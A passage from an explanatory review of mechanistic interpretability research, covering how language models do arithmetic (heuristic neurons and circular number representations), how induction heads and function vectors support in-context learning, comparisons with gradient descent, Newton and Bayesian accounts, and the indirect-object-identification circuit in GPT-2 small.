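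Plots of these neurons' activations for every pair of numbers showed simple patterns in many of them. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those results. Others respond to a particular remainder, a digit pattern or two identical numbers. Each acts as a heuristic, a simple rule that helps on some inputs, and the model adds up their contributions.

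Such rules can combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that for 226 − 68 one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results from 140 to 160, and a third promotes results that end in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because no neuron has to compute the answer alone and the order of their contributions doesn't matter.

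An automatic procedure assigned at least one heuristic to 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. A neuron matched a heuristic if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped by at least 60% with the prompts the heuristic covers, which is a loose criterion. The researchers also drew up the list of heuristics by looking at neurons, and they acknowledge that it reflects human ideas of what counts as a pattern.

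Their interventions are stronger evidence for the labels than the classification is. When they silenced all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it covered fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and the drop on other prompts was generally smaller. They also used the labels to choose which neurons to silence for each prompt. Silencing the neurons whose rules applied to the prompt lowered accuracy much more than silencing an equal number whose rules did not.

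Missing rules don't seem to explain the model's mistakes. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer. Some neurons did not fire on every prompt that their rule covered.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed the heuristics through the training of Pythia-6.9B. At every checkpoint they examined, silencing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, whereas the small networks memorised answers before they learned to add. However, their first checkpoint was 23,000 steps into training, when the model could already do arithmetic well, so an earlier method might have disappeared by then.

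### One module for sums, weekdays and months

The most detailed account so far is of an addition module in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes it, as does Goodfire's shorter report on the same research, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The model uses the module for sums such as 6 + 8 and for questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

Like the small networks, the module adds positions on several circles, but the periods of its circles suit decimal numbers. The number n sits at 360 × n/T degrees on a circle of period T, so 17 + 25 works like this on four of the circles:

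| Period | 17 | 25 | Sum of the angles | Answer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (180°) | 1 (180°) | 360°, or 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 2 (144°) | 0 (0°) | 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 7 (252°) | 5 (180°) | 432°, or 72° | 2 |
| 100 | 17 (61.2°) | 25 (90°) | 151.2° | 42 |

No carry passes between circles. On the circle of period 10, 7 + 5 wraps around to 2, while the circle of period 100 represents the whole sum, 12.

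As in the small networks, several circles together are more reliable than one. Neighbouring numbers on the circle of period 100 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so if the model's result came out at 149 degrees instead of 151.2, the closest number would be 41. The circle of period 2 rules out 41 because the answer must be even, which leaves 42 as the closest number. The researchers found two neurons in layer 18 that distinguish odd from even. When they silenced these two neurons, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers.

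They located the module with distributed alignment search, training it separately for sums, weekdays, months and hours. Just before layer 18's MLP, they could change the starting month or the number of months independently, and the model gave the predicted answer in more than 93% of test pairs. Just after the MLP, they mostly failed to change the starting month but could swap the whole result. They found the same change at the same layer for weekdays and hours. For plain sums, they could change one number independently only about 60% of the time, so what the MLP receives in that case is less clear.

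Two findings suggest that the model does not answer by moving six places around the circle on which it represents months. First, the researchers could detect this circle at the token for the starting month, but at the last token they could not detect it reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the inputs. Second, the model answered every question correctly when the result stayed within the year but only 55% when the count passed December, even though moving from December to January on a circle is no harder than any other step.

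The strongest evidence for ordinary addition comes from swapping the module's results between tasks. Asking which month comes six months after August, the eighth month, corresponds to the sum 8 + 6 = 14. When the researchers inserted the module's result from this question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, and no month became more likely. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although the answer to both is September.

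This prediction held for over 60% of the examples, counting cases in which the model gave a number exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The researchers suggest that the model does not need to represent hundreds when it works with months. This fits the fact that 14 and 114 are in the same place on every circle in the table.

Inserting results from plain sums into the other tasks also worked. After the researchers inserted the result of 6 + 8, the model tended to answer questions about months with "February". The success rate for months was about the same as the model's normal accuracy, and it was at least 40% for all three cyclic tasks.

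These swaps also help explain the model's mistakes. It often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When the researchers inserted results from wrongly answered questions into plain sums, the model produced the right total 63% of the time. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total back into a month. How it does that conversion is still unknown.

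### Inside the module

The researchers attribute most of this layer's computation to 28 neurons, or 0.2% of its MLP. They selected neurons whose outputs lie mostly along the directions that encode the result of a sum. The table shows accuracy when they silenced either these 28 neurons or the layer's other neurons. The weekday, month and hour questions cover at most one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | Others silenced | The 28 silenced | Guessing |
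|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

These tests left the rest of the model intact, so they show only that the 28 neurons are nearly sufficient for layer 18's work. Accuracy stays well above guessing even without these neurons, so other parts of the model contribute too. The researchers also think their cut-off, chosen by eye, missed some neurons with long periods, because most of the additional errors involved large numbers.

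Each neuron belongs to a group with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. It fires at regular intervals as the sum increases, and its output is an arrow in the plane of the circle with the same period. The arrow's length depends on how strongly the neuron fires. A group's arrows add up to one that points to the answer's position on the circle. In "four hours after 18:00", for example, the combined arrow for period 5 points to 2, because 22 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5.

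Each neuron multiplies two numbers, as described earlier for recent models, so it can combine two inputs. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. In one neuron, for example, the first factor is large when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is large when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Trigonometric addition requires products of this kind, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. However, the factors separate the two inputs clearly only in the cyclic tasks. For plain sums, both factors in all 28 neurons respond to both numbers.

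### Steering the sum

The researchers also tried to set the sum directly. They trained probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of the total for each period, then used the same directions to change the total in questions about months, weekdays and hours. If s and c are the two readings for period T, the distance from the centre is r = √(s² + c²). To steer towards a new total n′, they set the readings to

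s′ = α r sin(2πn′/T), c′ = α r cos(2πn′/T),

where α controls the strength. In "What month is four months after March?", the normal total is 7, so steering it to 6 should produce "June" instead of "July". On average, the model shifted towards the intended answers in all the tasks, even though the probes had come from sums alone.

These results used α = 10, which moves the readings ten times as far from the centre as normal. An intervention this strong can show that later layers are able to extract the total from the circles, but it can't show that the circles alone determine the answer at their normal strength. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Steering also varied between prompts, working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January".

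Months follow the usual numbering, with January as 1, but weekdays fit the account less well. The swaps with plain sums worked best if Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers have no good explanation for the difference. The damage from silencing the 28 neurons suggests that the model uses them for weekdays, but how it numbers the days is unclear.

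*Arithmetic in the Wild* covers only this model and questions that count forwards, not ones like "four months before July". The model was poor at explicit modular arithmetic such as "(a + b) mod 12", so a shared module doesn't make it equally good at every question that addition could answer.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If a model has a general mechanism for addition, rewording a sum should not change which neurons matter. Naganna and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and identified the most important neurons for each format.

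The three lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Longer lists included more neurons that mattered in only one format. The neurons common to all three lists also tended to follow the same type of heuristic in each format. This suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons and that each format also uses some neurons of its own.

Naganna and colleagues then looked for calculations that a model got right in one format but wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers. They conclude that the failures come from how the shared neurons activate rather than from separate circuits.

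The transfer partly supports that conclusion, because it shows that later layers can use these neurons' output in either format. But the copied activations come from a successful run on the same numbers and probably already contain much of the answer. Inserting them could therefore correct the output no matter what went wrong earlier, including in components that only one format uses.

### Do heuristics and circles describe the same neurons?

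For addition, at least, heuristics and geometric representations seem to describe much the same neurons at different levels, although Naganna and colleagues list them as alternative explanations of arithmetic. A neuron that fires when the sum ends in 2 follows a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' scheme. In the account of the addition module, it would belong to the group with period 10 and contribute one arrow to that group's circle. Alone it promotes many wrong answers, but several such arrows together can identify the right remainder. In both descriptions, the order in which neurons contribute doesn't matter.

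Heuristics about ranges may correspond to long periods in the same way, but the two descriptions then make different predictions. A neuron with period 100 that fires for results between 50 and 80 should also fire between 150 and 180, whereas a neuron that has learned a single range should fire only in that range. A neuron that follows a regular wave should also respond predictably to untested sums, while a learned rule could have arbitrary gaps. None of these studies compares how well the two descriptions predict the same neurons' responses to new sums.

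Each description also covers something the other leaves out. Heuristics extend to all four operations and include patterns that circles do not capture, such as two identical numbers. Circles explain why the rules fit together well enough to produce exact sums, and how a result from a question about months can become a number in a plain sum. Nikankin and colleagues are therefore right that circles only partly explain arithmetic in language models.

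The title *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* goes too far for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. The addition module computes remainders in parallel, combines them into a total, and passes it to later layers. When researchers swap that total between tasks, they can often predict the new answer. These steps are an algorithm in the ordinary sense, even though the model carries them out imprecisely and other parts of the model also contribute.

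### Separate digits and multiplication

These accounts may not apply to models that split numbers into digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, has a separate token for each digit and so needs additional steps to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues also expect that studying such models might lead to different conclusions, since column addition depends on separate digits.

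Multiplying long numbers is harder still because digits far apart affect each other. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on four products of single digits, such as the first digit of one number times the last digit of the other, and on carries from the right. *Arithmetic in the Wild* cites *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai et al., 2025), which traces the difficulty to these long-range dependencies.

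## How do models pick up a pattern or a task from the prompt?

A language model can use information that appears only in its prompt, even though its parameters stay fixed. After reading an unfamiliar name once, it predicts the name better the next time. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it can answer "Yellow". Researchers call this in-context learning. Some measure it by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start. Others use few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model gets a task right after a few worked examples. Performance on the two measures depends on different attention heads.

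### Copying what came next last time

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and later A again. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict that B comes next. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, writes information about the preceding token into the residual stream at each position, so the position of B also records that A came just before. At the second A, the later head, called an induction head, forms a query that matches the keys of positions preceded by A. It therefore attends to B and copies it, which raises B's logit.

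This takes two layers because, without the mark, the key at B would contain no information about A. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it can't be a stored table of common word pairs.

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in two-layer models in 2021. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning in language models of every size. The researchers identified the heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. To count as an induction head, a head has to attend to the token that followed the previous copy of the current token, and raise the logit of the token it attends to.

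More than one mechanism can meet this definition. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some induction heads in GPT-2 work differently. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position number to the current token. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting the loss on the 500th token from the loss on the 50th. They studied 34 transformers and offered six lines of evidence for the claim that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. The table shows how strongly they thought each line of evidence supports that claim.

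| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form just as in-context learning improves | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Making the heads easier to form shifts the improvement | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also match abstract patterns | – | Plausibility only |
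| The known mechanism ought to improve prediction | Weak, mechanistic | – |
| Small and large models look alike on these measures | – | Analogy |

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. But the models may have learned something else at that point, such as how to combine layers in general, that made both changes possible.

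To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it:

new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1),

where training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. This does the previous-token head's job, so a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models did then develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The change made less difference in large models.

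The clearest result came from small models without MLPs, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their full-scale models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational. They did examine individual heads in a 13-billion-parameter model. One head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. In a list that mixed pairs like "July bird" and "blue pear", another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These heads show that a copying mechanism can extend to similar items as well as identical ones, but a few examples can't show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

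Later work confirmed that larger models need induction heads for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested pretrained models on artificial token sequences. When the researchers set the outputs of all induction heads to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Doing the same to an equal number of other heads had little effect.

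In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) offer a partial theory of why induction heads take time to form. They found that in a simplified transformer, the training time needed grows with the square of the context length. They proved that training this model stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and in their experiments only three of those accounted for the emergence of the induction head.

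### A vector that stands for the task

To complete "Corn →" with "Yellow", the model has to infer from the examples that the task is to name a colour, and then apply that task to corn. It can't copy the answer, because "Yellow" appears nowhere in the prompt.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested whether these two steps can be separated in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave a model the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. If the saved vector represents the task rather than the answer for plums, the model should give the colour of corn.

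This worked on 18 simple tasks, including translation, antonyms and capitals. With the vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they normally have with examples, compared with 10% to 20% when they had neither examples nor a task vector. The models also followed the vector when it conflicted with the prompt. In one test, the examples in the prompt gave the last item of a list, but the inserted vector came from prompts whose examples gave the first item. The model returned the first item 78% of the time.

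Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They first averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then patched in the averages, one head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest effects, out of 448. The function vector for task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

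v_t = Σ ā_t (over the selected heads).

The researchers then added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
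| Llama 2 70B, shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The figures include only queries that the model could answer after ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it.

The antonym vector is the same for every word, so it can't contain the answer. It also loses most of its effect when researchers add it in late layers. Both facts suggest that it selects a task for later layers to carry out. How those layers find the opposite of a particular word is a separate question, closely related to how models look up facts.

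Neither team explained how the model builds the vector from the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, but describes the mechanism as poorly understood. Hendel and colleagues caution that one vector may not be enough for more complex tasks, such as arithmetic reasoning.

### Which heads matter for learning from examples?

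By 2024, induction heads and function vectors were competing explanations of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt scored every head on both mechanisms and took the top 2% for each. In seven models, no head was on both lists, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were related, since the top heads for one mechanism typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other.

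When the researchers chose which heads to remove by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads stayed in place. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when the top induction heads were kept. Earlier studies may therefore have credited induction heads with effects that came from heads with both properties.

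The result reversed when Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to name two different abilities. Induction heads remain a good explanation of how models continue repeated text, but they are no longer the leading explanation of few-shot learning in larger models.

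The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their causal effect on few-shot answers, whereas they selected induction heads for their attention to random repeated tokens. This makes it less surprising that function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by choosing the heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others.

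Induction heads may still help models develop few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, around the time that few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had scored highly as induction heads earlier in training and then lost that behaviour, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism may help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. To test this, researchers could prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still appear.

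### Learning by gradient descent inside the model

Other studies test whether a transformer can run a standard learning algorithm on the examples in its prompt. They mostly use linear regression, where the correct methods are well known. The prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a rule y = w·x, and the model must predict y for a new input x without being given w.

Gradient descent starts with a guess for w and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error. For the squared error

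L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

the gradient is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. At w = 0 this equals −Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step with learning rate η gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ,

and the prediction for the new input is

w·x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and η = 0.2. The prediction is

0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.2 × 30 = 6,

which is correct, since both pairs follow y = 2x.

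An attention head without the softmax, called a linear attention head, can compute this sum. Suppose each example's token contains both xᵢ and yᵢ. The head uses xᵢ as the key, yᵢ as the value and x as the query, so each score is xᵢ·x. Multiplying each value by its score and adding the results gives Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x). The head's output weights supply the factor η.

The same formula resembles an induction head if every token has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Then xᵢ·x is zero unless the two tokens are the same, so the sum copies only the values that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, who devised this one-layer construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), also suggest that induction heads could be a special case of learning by gradient descent.

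To test whether training leads a transformer to do this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. The trained layer had the same loss as one well-tuned step of gradient descent and made almost the same predictions. Both got worse in the same way on inputs outside the training range. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones closely enough that averaging them left the loss unchanged. This is strong evidence about the mechanism because it comes from comparing the weights as well as the predictions.

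The match is looser in deeper models. They did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, so von Oswald and colleagues modified the algorithm to transform the inputs at each step as well:

xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ) xⱼ,

where X contains all the example inputs and γ is a tuned constant. This corrects for the fact that the examples may vary much more in some directions than in others. The modified algorithm matched the predictions of a five-layer model almost perfectly after they tuned its constants for each layer. But averaging this model's weights with the constructed ones no longer preserved the loss. Models with softmax attention also fit the account less well.

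Ordinary prompts present another difficulty because they usually put x and y in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on such prompts and found that it performed like one step of gradient descent, not two. Just before the model's performance jumped during training, its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token. They infer that this layer copies each x and its y into the same token, and that the second layer performs the gradient step. An induction circuit also begins by copying information between neighbouring tokens.

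Theoretical work limits how far the one-layer result extends. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) studies one linear-attention layer trained to predict sequences in which each vector is a fixed matrix times the one before. It proves that the trained layer performs one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does not perform plain gradient descent.

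### Other algorithms that fit better

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied the same hypothesis in parallel in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*. They proved that transformers can also implement ridge regression, which finds the best w while penalising large values. They then trained standard transformers on eight-dimensional regression problems and compared the models' predictions with those of several textbook methods.

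The best match depended on how many layers the model had. Models with one layer were closest to one gradient step, though the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which computes the w with the smallest squared error. The 16-layer model matched least squares even with fewer than eight examples, when many values of w fit the data perfectly. It behaved as if it had chosen the smallest such w, as the standard form of least squares does.

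Gradient descent also approaches the least-squares answer if it takes enough steps, so a model that gives this answer could still be using gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared how quickly predictions improve from one layer to the next. They trained a separate output layer for each of the model's layers to get its provisional answer.

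The alternative they considered is the iterative Newton method. Let S = XᵀX summarise the example inputs, with one example in each row of X. The method repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse of S:

M_new = 2M − M S M, w = M Xᵀy.

In the earlier example, S = 1² + 2² = 5 and Xᵀy = 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. If M starts at 0.1, then w starts at 1 and the prediction for the query 3 is 1 × 3 = 3. The table compares the next few updates with those of gradient descent, which starts from the same w and uses a learning rate of 0.1.

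| Updates | Gradient descent | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 4 | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

If we measure the error as a fraction of the right answer, each update of gradient descent halves it, while each update of Newton's method squares it. Starting from an error of one half, gradient descent would need 15 updates to get as close as Newton's method does in four.

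Fu and colleagues found that the transformers improved at about the same rate as Newton's method, with each middle layer making roughly as much progress as three Newton updates. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The transformers also did well on inputs that varied far more in some directions than in others. Such inputs slow gradient descent much more than they slow Newton's method.

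This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in these models, but it doesn't establish that they run Newton's method. Both of Fu and colleagues' similarity measures compare predictions, and other algorithms can improve just as fast. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that later work found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Newton's method by approximating the inverse indirectly. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) also offers an explanation for the resemblance. The correction for uneven inputs that von Oswald and colleagues added brings gradient descent closer to Newton's method, so the two accounts are more similar than they first appear.

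### Do pretrained language models learn this way?

These models were all trained only on sequences of examples, usually generated by linear rules. Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text and mostly face tasks with no obvious weight vector w. Fu and colleagues cite two studies of pretrained models that reached opposite conclusions. Dai and others found that language models given examples in the prompt behave much like models fine-tuned on those examples by gradient descent. Shen and others argued that pretrained models do not learn from prompt examples by gradient descent.

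Shuffling the examples often changes a language model's answer, but it can't change the prediction of the one-step formula, which is a sum. So the model can't be taking a single gradient descent step on all the examples together. It could still be doing gradient descent on one example at a time, because that result also depends on order, though not necessarily in the way the model's answer does.

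Function vectors don't settle the question either. Hendel and colleagues describe their task vector as the parameters of a rule that the model has learned from the examples, the role that w plays in regression. But the model could produce the vector by recognising a familiar task, such as translation, without reducing error step by step.

### The Bayesian account

Bayesian accounts describe what a model should predict when it is uncertain about the task. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible task, and updates these probabilities after each example. It then averages the predictions it would make under each task, weighted by the updated probabilities.

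For one-dimensional regression with noisy answers, this gives

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + σ²/τ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the slopes that the learner expects, centred on zero. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and σ² = τ², w is 10/6 and the prediction for 3 falls from 6 to 5. The learner treats part of the apparent slope as noise.

Akyürek and colleagues tested this by varying the noise and the spread of w in their training problems. In every case, the transformer's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression with the penalty σ²/τ² from Bayesian theory. This supports the Bayesian account of what the model predicts, but a program can compute the same ridge regression predictions without representing any probabilities.

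A more direct test is to look for the probabilities inside the model. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from sources with hidden states. An ideal observer can't see the hidden state but can assign a probability to each possible state and update these probabilities with every token. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

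Suppose a source is equally likely to be a fair coin or a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time. After one head, the probability of the biased coin is 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.25) = 0.6, and the probability of another head is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states may form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal in advance and found that a linear map from the residual stream reproduced it. Like any probe, this map doesn't show how the model updates the information.

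Other Bayesian work explains when models memorise. Suppose a model was trained on only two noisy tasks, y = x and y = 2.5x. Given (1, 2) and (2, 4), a memorising strategy would favour y = 2.5x, the closer task, and with little noise would predict about 7.5 for x = 3. A generalising strategy that allows any slope would predict about 6. Both are Bayesian but start from different priors.

Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, model a transformer's behaviour as a weighted average of two such strategies. The weights depend on each strategy's complexity and how well it explains the training data. Memorising becomes more complex as the number of training tasks grows, which favours generalising. Their formula predicted the transformers' outputs very accurately throughout training without using the networks' parameters, so it describes their behaviour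 and doesn't require the network to contain two separate strategies or calculate an average.

Eric Bigelow and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to pretrained language models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In their account, examples add evidence for a concept, while adding a steering vector to the activations changes the model's prior for it, so a strong vector should reduce the number of examples the model needs. Function vectors might also work by changing a prior, although a vector can raise the odds of a task without encoding a probability.

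### Behaving as if and computing by

To show that a model runs a particular algorithm, researchers need evidence that it uses the algorithm's intermediate results, as well as evidence that its predictions match. The one-layer regression model comes closest to this standard, because its weights match the construction. Akyürek and colleagues probed deeper models for intermediate results and could recover Σ xᵢyᵢ from around layer 7 and w from around layer 12, the order in which the textbook methods compute them. However, the probes had to be nonlinear to work well, and probing alone can't show that the model used either quantity.

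Swapping an intermediate result between prompts could distinguish the candidate algorithms. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), Newton's method ends with an estimate of 1/5 for the inverse of S. Adding the pair (3, 6) makes S 14 and the inverse 1/14. Suppose a researcher found where a model stores the inverse and, while the model processed the two-pair prompt, replaced that value with the one from the three-pair prompt. If the model multiplies the inverse by Σ xᵢyᵢ, which is still 10, its answer for the query 3 should change from 6 to 30/14, or about 2.14. One step of gradient descent has no such value to swap, because its learning rate is fixed in the weights.

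## How do models look up names, objects and facts?

An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and retrieves the token that followed it. That is not enough to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", because the model has to choose between two names that appeared earlier. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small makes this choice.

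They call the task indirect object identification, since "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". They built test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. The right name's average probability was only 49%, presumably because the sentence could also continue with a word like "the". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80% for the model, perhaps because it uses a stricter measure than a choice between two names.

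### Finding the name that occurs only once

The model could solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to see whether it does something similar. They used path patching, with replacement activations from sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names, and found 26 heads in seven classes.

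| Class | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | the word after the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | signal the repetition using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | the last token | make the name movers attend less to "John" |
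| Name movers (3) | the last token | attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name movers (2) | the last token | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers (8) | the last token | copy the name if the name movers are removed |

On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy any name they attend to, the researchers multiplied the vectors for many names by these heads' weights and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

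The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") pass on two signals, the repeated name itself and the position where it first occurred. The circuit avoids "John" mostly by passing along the position. When Wang and colleagues altered only the position signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

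Two findings were surprising. In this circuit, the induction heads' output controls what other heads ignore; it doesn't predict the next token. The negative name movers lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues speculate that they act as a hedge, which would reduce the model's loss when it would otherwise give a wrong answer a high probability.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads and uses them at only some token positions, so it covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs. When the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages on the three-name sentences, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. However, they left the MLPs intact in these tests. Removing every MLP except the first made the model unable to do the task, and the researchers did not explain what those MLPs contribute.

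The circuit also failed the strictest test of completeness, in which the researchers searched for the sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model differ most. The gap reached 3.09, almost the circuit's entire score. Removing random sets of the circuit's heads, or a whole class of them, affected the circuit and the full model in similar ways. The proposed procedure correctly predicts one kind of error. If an extra sentence mentions Mary again, so that both names are repeated, the share of wrong choices rises from 0.7% to 23%.

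### Keeping pairs together

Repetition doesn't help when a prompt describes several people and asks about one of them. Suppose that a prompt states "Alice lives in the capital city of France", then places Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asks which city Bob lives in. The model has to keep Bob paired with Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that it marks the members of each pair with matching vectors. The activations for the person e and the country a in pair k are then

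person: f(e) + b_person(k)

country: f(a) + b_country(k),

where f represents the person or country itself and b is a binding vector that depends only on the pair. To answer, the model looks for the country whose binding vector matches Bob's.

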